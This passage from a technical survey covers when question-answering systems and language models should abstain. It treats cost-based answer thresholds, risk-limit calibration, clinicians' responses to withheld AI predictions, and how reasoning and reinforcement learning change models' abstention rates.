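The four-model experiment shows that a different score would favour a safeguard that already exists, but not that developers would respond by building models that guess less, which is the proposal's aim.

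### Asking for the answer that a system withheld

A reader can achieve low risk by withholding bad answers or by withholding nearly all answers. To tell these apart, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in two stages. The model first answers or abstains. If it abstains, the researchers require its best guess. The abstention was warranted if that guess is wrong, and it lost a correct answer if the guess is right.

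They calculate two rates from the results. The error capture rate is the share of all wrong answers, including forced guesses, that the model had withheld at first. Correct-answer retention is the share of all right answers that it had given without being forced. The balance between them is

J = error capture rate + correct-answer retention − 1

which is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and about 0 if it abstains at random. With a threshold of 0.6, the made-up reader withholds two of its three wrong answers and gives six of its seven right ones, so J is 0.67 + 0.86 − 1, or 0.52.

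I-CALM is a prompt that contains a request for a confidence score, a list of principles such as truthfulness and humility, and a payoff scheme of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 70%. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with simpler methods on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

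| Method | Coverage | Risk | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| Threshold on the model's stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |

The plain instruction has the lowest risk and would rank first by accuracy on answered questions, but the second stage shows that it withheld more than half of the right answers. I-CALM did slightly worse than a simple confidence threshold on this model but better on the other two. Its average J over the three models was 28.7% higher than that of the best method with the same coverage.

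A language model forced to guess after abstaining may not give the answer it would have given if it had never had the option to abstain. GPT-5 mini's figures imply that, counting forced guesses, it answered about 48% of all questions correctly with the plain instruction but only 45% with I-CALM, so the wording of the first stage seems to affect the guesses too. Span-copying readers avoid this problem because changing the threshold does not change their best span. Tran and colleagues' forced test was in effect a second stage for such readers. The organisers of the 2009 competition had already let systems submit their best candidate for questions they left unanswered.

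Every question in Zong and colleagues' test has an answer. On an unanswerable question from SQuAD 2.0, any forced guess is wrong, so the second stage would count every abstention as warranted and add no new information. Including such questions would raise the error capture rate of any reader that is good at spotting them, even if it did no better than chance at withholding wrong answers to answerable questions.

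## How sure should a system be before it answers when errors are costly?

A system should answer when answering has a higher expected value than abstaining. How sure it needs to be depends on how harmful wrong answers and needless abstentions are. For example, if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does no harm or good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

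### Deriving the threshold

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models, gives each outcome a value. L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and C is the penalty for a false abstention.

| | The passage has an answer | The passage has none |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Abstention | −C | 1 |

Suppose the passage certainly has an answer, and the reader's best span has a probability p of being right. Answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, and abstaining is worth −C. Answering is at least as good when

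p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With L = 9 and C = 0, the threshold is 0.9, which matches the stated confidence target for a penalty of 9. Raising C to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.8. If C is as large as L, the threshold is zero and the reader should always answer. Plain accuracy is one such case, because L and C are both 0.

Usually the reader can't be certain that an answer exists. If the probability that one exists is q, abstaining earns 1 with probability 1 − q and costs C with probability q, so the condition becomes

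p ≥ (L + 1 − q(1 + C)) / (1 + L)

Here p is the overall probability that the span is right, so it cannot exceed q. With L = 9, C = 1 and q = 0.95, the threshold is (10 − 1.9) / 10, or 0.81. It is slightly above 0.8 because abstaining now has a 5% chance of being the right response.

A lower q raises the threshold and also limits how high p can go. With the same costs and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.9 but p is at most 0.5, so the reader should abstain however good its best span looks. With L = 9 and C = 1, no span can reach the threshold unless q is at least 10/12, or about 83%. When errors are costly, a reader has to be fairly sure that an answer exists before the quality of its best span matters.

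SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule sets L and C to 0, which makes the threshold 1 − q. The reader should then answer whenever the probability that its span is right exceeds the probability that the passage has no answer. BERT makes the same comparison at a threshold of τ = 0, if its probabilities are accurate. With penalties, the rule needs both probabilities, not just their ratio. If there is a 5% chance that no answer exists, a reader that is 10% sure of its span should answer under SQuAD 2.0's rule, but with L = 9 and C = 0 it would need to be 90.5% sure.

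### Chow's rule

This threshold is a version of Chow's rule, which comes from early work on classifiers that can decline to classify. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for a loss of 1 for a wrong classification, 0 for a right one and c for a rejection. The classifier should reject a case if the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less.

To convert between the two, measure each outcome by how far it falls short of the best possible value, which is 1. A wrong answer loses 1 + L. An abstention loses 1 + C if an answer exists and nothing if none does, so its expected loss is q(1 + C). Dividing by 1 + L to make an error cost 1 gives

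c = q(1 + C) / (1 + L)

and 1 − c is the threshold above. The rejection cost now differs from question to question, but the 2023 paper's version of the rule allows for that.

Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. However, the rule can tolerate some error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c = 0.2, the classifier only has to determine whether a probability is above 0.8. An estimate of 0.96 would lead to the same decision as the true probability if that were 0.88.

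A reader's probabilities can be wrong by enough to change whether it answers. When Kamath and colleagues' reader gave its top answer a probability of 0.6 on unfamiliar questions, it was right only about 45% of the time. With L = 1, C = 0 and an answer certain to exist, the threshold is 0.5, so the reader would answer those questions when it should abstain.

### The break-even share with penalties

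RoBERTa's earlier break-even share of about 7.5% unanswerable questions assumed no penalties. Penalties for wrong answers make forcing harder to justify.

Forcing RoBERTa to answer raised its F1 on answerable questions from 84.8 to 91.4 in the experiment by Tran and colleagues. If we treat F1 as the share of questions answered correctly, a simplification because F1 includes partial credit, the forced version answered 8.6% of the answerable questions wrongly. The published scores do not separate the unforced version's wrong answers from its false abstentions. The assumption most favourable to forcing is that the unforced version gave just as many wrong answers.

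Forcing then turns false abstentions into right answers on 6.6% of the answerable questions, which gains 1 + C each time. On 81.7% of the unanswerable questions, it turns a right abstention into a wrong answer, which loses 1 + L. If s is the share of unanswerable questions, the two effects cancel out when

s / (1 − s) = (6.6 / 81.7) × (1 + C) / (1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Cost of a false abstention (C) | Confidence needed if an answer exists | Forcing RoBERTa pays below |
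|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5% unanswerable |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.5% |

Only the ratio of 1 + C to 1 + L matters, so equal penalties give the original 7.5%. At least 41% of the queries in Natural Questions have no answer on the page. If RoBERTa did as well there as on SQuAD 2.0, forced answering would be better only if 1 + C were about 8.6 times 1 + L. With L = 9, the penalty for a false abstention, C, would have to be about 85.

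Even these shares favor forcing too much, because some of the answers that a reader withholds are wrong. With L = 9 and C = 0, new wrong answers on 0.7% of the answerable questions would cancel the gain, even if every question had an answer. Tran and colleagues did not score the withheld answers on ordinary passages, but when a misleading sentence made RoBERTa switch to abstaining, the answers it withheld had an average F1 of only 44.7. If C is 0, forcing those answers does more harm than good once L is above about 0.8. If L is 9, forcing them helps only when C is above about 4.5.

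### Limiting the risk instead

Many developers would struggle to put numbers on L and C. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine setting them for a car's autopilot that can disengage. Standard measures imply values for L and C even when developers don't choose them. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake in a yes-or-no decision as equally serious. They propose scoring a model over a range of plausible penalties for mistakes, weighted by how likely each penalty is.

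Another option is to set a limit on risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, and answer as many questions as the limit allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method of choosing a threshold from a labelled sample guarantees that the probability of the true risk exceeding the limit is less than a small number δ. If k of the n answers above a threshold are wrong, the highest plausible risk is the value b that solves

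Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of k or fewer mistakes in n answers if the true risk is b. With no mistakes, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Even a reader that makes no mistakes would need 29 labelled answers to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

The method divides δ among the thresholds it tries because each one is another chance to be wrong. A sample of 1,000 questions requires ten tries, which raises the number of flawless answers required from 29 to 51.

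Strict risk limits can greatly reduce coverage. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.001. Their better network classified 96% of new images with a risk limit of 25%, 65% with a limit of 10%, and 26% with a limit of 2%. The measured risk was below the limit each time.

A 10% risk limit is more lenient than a requirement to be 90% sure of each answer, because it applies to the average. Suppose a reader has 80 answers that are each 98% likely to be right and 20 that are each 60% likely. If it gives all 100, its expected risk is 9.6%, which is within the limit. But if L = 9, C = 0 and every question is certain to have an answer, the 80 strong answers gain 64 points and the 20 weak ones lose 60. Withholding the weak answers would raise the expected total from 4 points to 64. A developer who cares about the harm from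 each error should therefore not treat a risk limit as a substitute for the cost rule.

### A method for question answering

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, adapt this approach to language models. Their method, published in August, tries to stay under the limit while giving more answers:

1. Run the model on labelled questions and sort its answers from most to least confident.
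2. Go down the list with a running total. For a limit of 15%, add 0.85 for each wrong answer and subtract 0.15 for each right one. The total is zero or below whenever at most 15% of the answers so far are wrong.
3. Add a safety margin about as large as one extra wrong answer. Choose the longest list for which the total was never above zero at any earlier point.

The third step avoids thresholds that meet the limit only by luck. But as printed, it would usually reject every threshold, because after one right answer the total is −0.15, and adding the margin of about 0.85 brings it above zero. Several right answers tied for the highest confidence could prevent this, but otherwise the published results must come from a slightly different procedure.

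Lin and Dong tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They set a risk limit of 15% and split the data at random 100 times. The table gives averages over the two models.

| Way of choosing the threshold | CoQA: answered | CoQA: limit exceeded | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
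| Most lenient one that meets the limit on the sample | 58.6% | 64% of trials | 64.3% | 69% of trials |
| Exact upper bound, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula | 39.1% | 3% | 51.4% | 2% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 46.2% | 13% | 58.7% | 8% |

Choosing whichever threshold looked good on the sample exceeded the risk limit about two times in three. Lin and Dong's method answered about seven more questions per hundred than the exact bound, but exceeded the limit more often. Its guarantee is weaker. As the labelled sample grows indefinitely, the average risk approaches the limit or stays below it, but nothing is guaranteed for any particular sample. With only 100 labelled CoQA questions, 26% of the trials exceeded the limit.

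No method can meet an error limit that the model's confidence scores do not support. With the limit at 5%, Lin and Dong's method answered only about one question in ten. It found no acceptable threshold in 16% of the CoQA trials and 22% of the MedMCQA trials.

### When the questions change

These guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the future ones are independent draws from the same source. The more recent guarantees in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (November 2026) also require independent draws, or the slightly weaker condition that the order of the questions carries no information. Lin and Dong leave the case where the questions change to future work.

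A rise in the share of unanswerable questions can push a system over a limit on the share of its answers that are wrong. Under the assumptions of the break-even calculation, a RoBERTa reader that can abstain gives wrong answers to 8.6% of answerable questions and 18.3% of unanswerable ones. If 10% of the questions are unanswerable, about 11% of its answers are wrong. With the same reader and threshold, about 24% are wrong if half the questions are unanswerable.

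Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, used labelled questions from SQuAD to set a threshold for answering questions about news articles from NewsQA. The goal was to answer at least 60% of the NewsQA questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. A simple method that treated its estimates as accurate reported meeting this goal in 99.9% of trials with Llama 3 8B, but 27.8% of the answers were wrong. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger model, it reported success in only one of 1,000 trials, and 21.9% of the answers in that trial were wrong.

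Liu and colleagues' own method does not always certify a threshold, and it certified none in all 2,000 trials. That alone is weak evidence that the goal was unattainable, because the method is extremely cautious. In simulations, it certified a threshold in 8 of 1,024 settings, while a version given exact information about how the questions had changed did so in 583.

The NewsQA answer key gives stronger evidence. With the risk held to 10%, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. With a limit of 20%, DeepSeek could still answer only about 53%. More labelled data would not have helped, and the developer would have needed a better model or a more modest goal.

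Their method also assumes that the chance of an error on any given kind of question stays the same, even if the mix of questions changes. It needs a sample of the new questions, which can be unlabeled. A developer who can label even a few hundred of the new questions could choose the threshold on those instead, which avoids the problem until the questions change again.

### What an abstention costs

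The value of C depends on what happens after the system abstains. Some designs set it very low. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume no penalty for abstaining on a scientific claim, and they penalize wrongly supporting a claim more than wrongly rejecting one. If a correct verdict also carries no penalty, Chow's rule would have the system abstain whenever it is less than certain. Their system avoids this only because they set its confidence threshold separately.

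Someone usually has to deal with the questions a system declines to answer. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that its guarantee does not cover rejected cases, which need human review or a more specialised model. Lei and colleagues treat each needless refusal as using up part of a shared budget for follow-up requests. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a medical system can ask for more information about the patient or pass the case to a clinician. Asking may cause a short delay, while a handover takes up a clinician's time.

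If a person reviews every abstention, the cost rule takes a simpler form. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability h, including about whether an answer exists, and the review costs R in time and delay. The system should answer when

p ≥ h − R / (1 + L)

The system should answer when it is about as reliable as the reviewer, with a somewhat lower threshold to account for the burden of review, R. If the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 9, R is 0.5 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.90. A longer review queue raises R and lowers the threshold.

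False abstentions can be common enough to overwhelm the reviewers. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric test, most language models gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose, even though the prompt allowed them to abstain. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of these incomplete cases, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

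### How clinicians respond when a system abstains

The formula for human review assumes that people do as well after an abstention as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

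Each clinician first treated three patients without help, then six with predictions from an AI model. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and in their place displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

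| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the wrong predictions were withheld, unneeded treatments returned to about their original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, a statistically significant increase from 31%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. For severe breathing problems, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so abstaining could hurt patients even when it looks safe on average.

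Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though participants had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this before they could continue. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the withheld ones. In an earlier study of wildlife conservation by Bondi and colleagues, withholding predictions did reduce the harm from a faulty model, but participants there saw either all of its output or none.

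The experiment always presented the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later mistakes. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training might help. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups properly. The design also favoured abstention, because only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system would probably withhold more correct predictions, because its errors aren't known in advance.

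If a reviewer's accuracy fell by 7 points after an abstention, as it did here, the threshold in the example above would drop from 0.90 to 0.83. An extractive model's abstention could be even easier to misread, since "no answer" sounds like a statement about the document.

The survey took about 20 minutes, too short to show whether people stop relying on a system that often abstains. If they do, C should include some of the value of the good answers they would miss. A developer could estimate this loss by tracking whether users come back after an abstention.

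### Showing a best guess with its evidence

A system can also highlight its best span in the passage and let the user judge it. This lowers the penalty for a wrong answer if the user can quickly tell it is wrong. Suppose L = 9, C = 1 and an answer certainly exists, which gives the usual threshold of 0.8. If users catch 90% of wrong answers and treat them as abstentions, the average penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8. The threshold then falls to 0.8 / 2.8, or about 0.29, if checking takes almost no time.

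Contract review may be a good use for such guesses. A lawyer can dismiss an irrelevant passage in seconds, but overlooking a clause can be expensive. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for an irrelevant span and 9 for a false abstention. The penalties differ because a lawyer who sees nothing moves on, while one who sees a wrong span keeps looking. The best span is then worth showing whenever the chance that the contract has the clause is at least 1.2 / 10, or 12%. About 30% of the questions in CUAD have a relevant clause, so forcing one guess per question could make sense even though it would score badly under SQuAD 2.0's rule.

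Forcing a guess from every window of a long contract would not make sense. If a window has only a 1% chance of containing the clause, any span from it has at most a 1% chance of being correct, far below the threshold of about 0.92. A lawyer who had to read hundreds of irrelevant spans would also start to overlook relevant ones.

Showing a guess works less well when checking it takes judgement. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, but wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy from 62% to 50%. Those predictions came as scores without supporting evidence, so a highlighted sentence might be easier to check. But a highlighted sentence can also mislead someone who sees "Bald Eagle Protection Act" marked as the name of the 1937 treaty and doesn't notice that the passage gives that law a different date. If software acts on the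 answer before anyone reads it, the evidence cannot prevent the error, and the full cost L applies.

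## Do large language models face the same trade-off?

Large language models face a similar trade-off. Training or prompting that helps them answer more questions correctly often also makes them answer questions they should decline. The trade-off is usually better than when an extractive reader is forced to answer, because some of these changes improve the answers as well as making the model answer more often.

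A span-copying reader scores its spans and "no answer", and a developer can move the threshold τ between them. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and it can copy a phrase from the passage, reword it, or use a fact learned in training. An abstention such as "The passage doesn't say" is one of many possible replies, so developers have no standard setting like τ to control it. They influence abstention through instructions, training, or a separate filter that withholds some replies.

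### The choice before the first word

Something like a no-answer score does exist just before the model starts to write. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured it from the scores that a model gives to every possible first token. They listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and defined

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

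A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering, much as BERT answers when its best span scores higher than "no answer" at a threshold of 0. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue provide a text with each question, while KUQ contains questions that have no definite answer and provides no text. Averaged over all three datasets, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The margin ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0.

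Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. They put an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP sublayer, the components that make up a model's layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates either open or closed. They counted a component as answer-promoting if its gate stayed open when pushed to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed when pushed to open. Together, the two groups made up 2% to 12% of a model's components, and the answer-promoting ones tended to be in earlier layers.

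Amplifying either group up to threefold traded one kind of mistake for the other.

| Change to the model | False abstentions | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Moving a reader's threshold has the same effect. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold left almost no false abstentions, which is close to forced answering. But when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

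Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models fail because of poor control rather than lack of knowledge, since the signal to abstain is present but appears late and is too weak. The amplification results support the claim that the signal is too weak. But removing the answer-promoting components also made the models answer more often, which is hard to reconcile with a division into two opposing groups. For the smallest Llama on SQuAD, the margin ranked only 64% of pairs correctly, which is weak evidence that the model had the knowledge to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

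They also trained a small neural network to predict from these components' outputs whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, but the averages imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The verifier that Hu and colleagues added to extractive readers also helped mainly by reducing false abstentions. An existing detector called HaMI, trained on the models' wider internal states, reached about 79%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding these components.

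Larger models are much better at this task. In the SQuAD 2.0 test by Sekharan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 8.5% of the questions labelled unanswerable.

### How training can switch abstention off

During training, a language model can lose its tendency to abstain even if abstaining remains an option. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a dataset that pairs long passages with questions whose answers depend on a date. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. Karina had divorced in 1965, so the right response is to abstain, but OpenAI's GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

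They first trained the smaller model to imitate worked examples of reasoning (supervised fine-tuning). The model then produced its own replies, and training made the ones that earned a higher reward more likely (reinforcement learning). On TimeQA, it reached 43.4% exact match on the easier questions and 35.8% on the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o.

The same method almost eliminated abstention on SQuAD 2.0, which the models were not trained on. The counts below are for models trained on the easier TimeQA questions. The SQuAD test included 1,531 unanswerable questions.

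| Model | Training | Right abstentions | Unanswerable questions answered | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None on TimeQA | 1,266 | 265 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Supervised | 1,052 | 479 | 665 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement | 11 | 1,520 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None on TimeQA | 193 | 1,338 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 1,062 | 469 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning cut the smaller model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 83% to under 1%. It also eliminated nearly all of the model's false abstentions, so the result looks much like forced answering. The larger model initially answered almost every question, and supervised training made it abstain more. Zhou and colleagues group SQuAD 2.0 with multiple-choice tests, so these figures may not be directly comparable with an extractive reader's.

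The reward helps explain the result. In its main version, a fully correct answer earned 2 points, a correct abstention 1 and a mistake of either kind 0, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. If a model cannot tell which, abstaining earns 0.124 points on average, so answering earns more whenever the chance of a fully correct answer is above 6.2%.

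When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the model went to the other extreme and always abstained. The mix of questions matters in the same way when a developer tunes a reader's threshold, but a threshold is easy to change later, whereas the developer would have to retrain this model.

### Reasoning and AbstentionBench

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them to do so by rewarding right answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning made models worse at noticing when information is missing.

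AbstentionBench evaluates 20 models on 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, supply a text. Others contain questions about unknown facts, matters of opinion or events after the model's training, or questions that rest on a false premise. One example gives a drug's dose per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The overall results therefore describe abstention in general, not only abstention when a passage lacks the answer.

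A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. The definition was broad, so a reply could count if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out which part of the question had no answer. The classifications were correct on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised, and often invented the missing information. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

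Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 improved its answers to mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to abstention.

Results for Tülu 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, suggest which stages reduce abstention. Supervised training and training on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The exception was questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the group closest to SQuAD 2.0's. Abstention on those fell sharply during supervised training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, then reduced abstention more generally.

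A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more false abstentions. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, all now old.

### UtilityBench and newer models

Models from 2026 show the same pattern. UtilityBench, whose scoring rule gave the cost-based threshold in the previous section, has 15,000 questions. Half come from AbstentionBench and require a refusal. The rest are answerable and come from 17 datasets, including 400 questions from SQuAD 2.0.

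Lei and colleagues gave each question its own penalty for a wrong answer. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences, then used a statistical model to turn these choices into penalties. Twenty-five people made the same kind of judgement for 1,500 of the questions, and the rank correlation between their ordering and the models' was 0.71. The penalties therefore broadly agree with human opinion, but they are rough estimates and do not measure actual harm.

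Lei and colleagues ran four models with their reasoning mode off and then on. This is a cleaner comparison than AbstentionBench's because it uses the same model both times. In the table, the utility score runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, and the setting for GPT-5.6 Luna is its highest level of reasoning. The last column applies the break-even formula for forced answering to these figures, giving the share of refusal questions below which reasoning gets more responses right overall.

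| Model | Right answers, answerable questions | Right refusals, refusal questions | Change in utility score | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% | +0.033 | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% | +0.002 | 51% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% | −0.001 | 46% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% | −0.057 | 35% |

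Reasoning raised the share of right answers and lowered the share of right refusals in all four models. But the break-even shares are far above the 7.5% for forcing RoBERTa. Forcing only makes a reader give answers it had already found, whereas reasoning can find better ones. Luna's results show both effects. On answerable questions, its needless refusals fell from about 11.6% to 3.9%, and its wrong answers from about 27.1% to 19.5%. Each change accounts for roughly half of the 15-point gain in right answers.

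Reasoning is less attractive when wrong answers are penalized heavily. If every wrong answer carried a penalty of 9 and a needless refusal carried none, Luna's break-even share would fall from 49% to about 34%. Most of the benefit came with the lowest level of reasoning, at which Luna already answered 75.5% of the answerable questions correctly and correctly refused 66.0% of the unanswerable ones. Going from the lowest to the highest level raised correct answers by about 1 point but lowered correct refusals by more than 3.

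Newer models were not always better at declining. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But it correctly refused only 62.4% of the refusal questions, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5, and its utility score was slightly lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility score, with only 61.7% of the answerable questions answered correctly but 91.9% of the refusal questions correctly refused.

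All these models had a prompt that allowed them to refuse. When Lei and colleagues removed it from four of them, each answered more than 70% of the questions, although half required a refusal. Asking the models to weigh the risk of each question before answering had inconsistent effects. A developer who knows how much harm each kind of error causes should probably not leave the model to estimate it.

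### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Reasoning need not harm abstention if training rewards abstaining. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that reasoning can harm abstention. Across six model families, the gap between answering and abstaining was larger in reasoning versions than in ordinary ones. The reasoning models usually noticed the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning but continued anyway.

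They therefore designed a reward that penalises whatever comes after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model correctly abstains after 20 sentences but first identifies the missing information in the fifth, the penalty is 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.375, so the reward is 0.625. If it had stopped at the fifth sentence, the reward would have been 1.

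After training with this reward, four small models recognised unanswerable questions more often, by about 15 points according to the paper's abstract and 17.5 according to its results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter on average. A plain length penalty shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

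The reward for stopping early may not be what improved abstention, though, because a reward for accuracy alone also helped, with a loss of about 2 points on answerable questions. All the versions gave credit for correct abstentions, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The simplest explanation is that models abstain more when training rewards it, and that the reward for stopping early mainly saves computation. It is unclear how far the result extends, because the training and test questions came from the same two collections and the largest of the four models had only 8 billion parameters.

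### Learning to abstain or filtering answers afterwards

A developer can train a language model to abstain, or let it answer every question and filter out the doubtful answers afterward. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from questions that the model must answer from memory, without a passage.

Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of systems at matched coverage came up earlier, wanted to know why abstention training sometimes works better. They split a system's risk into two abilities. Answering ability is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. If r₀ is the original model's error rate and c is the coverage, then

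risk = r₀ / c − answering ability − ((1 − c) / c) × distinguishing ability

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 of the 100, including 24 it had answered incorrectly. Among the other 70, it corrects 8 wrong answers and gets 3 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, a net gain of 5. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 wrong answers among the 70, a risk of 15.7%. Its answering ability is 5/70, or 7.1%, and its distinguishing ability is 24/30, or 80%.

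They applied this to TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%. A filter on the untrained model reached 84.6% when it used semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. A simpler filter based on the probability of the answer's words reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage over a good filter was better answers.

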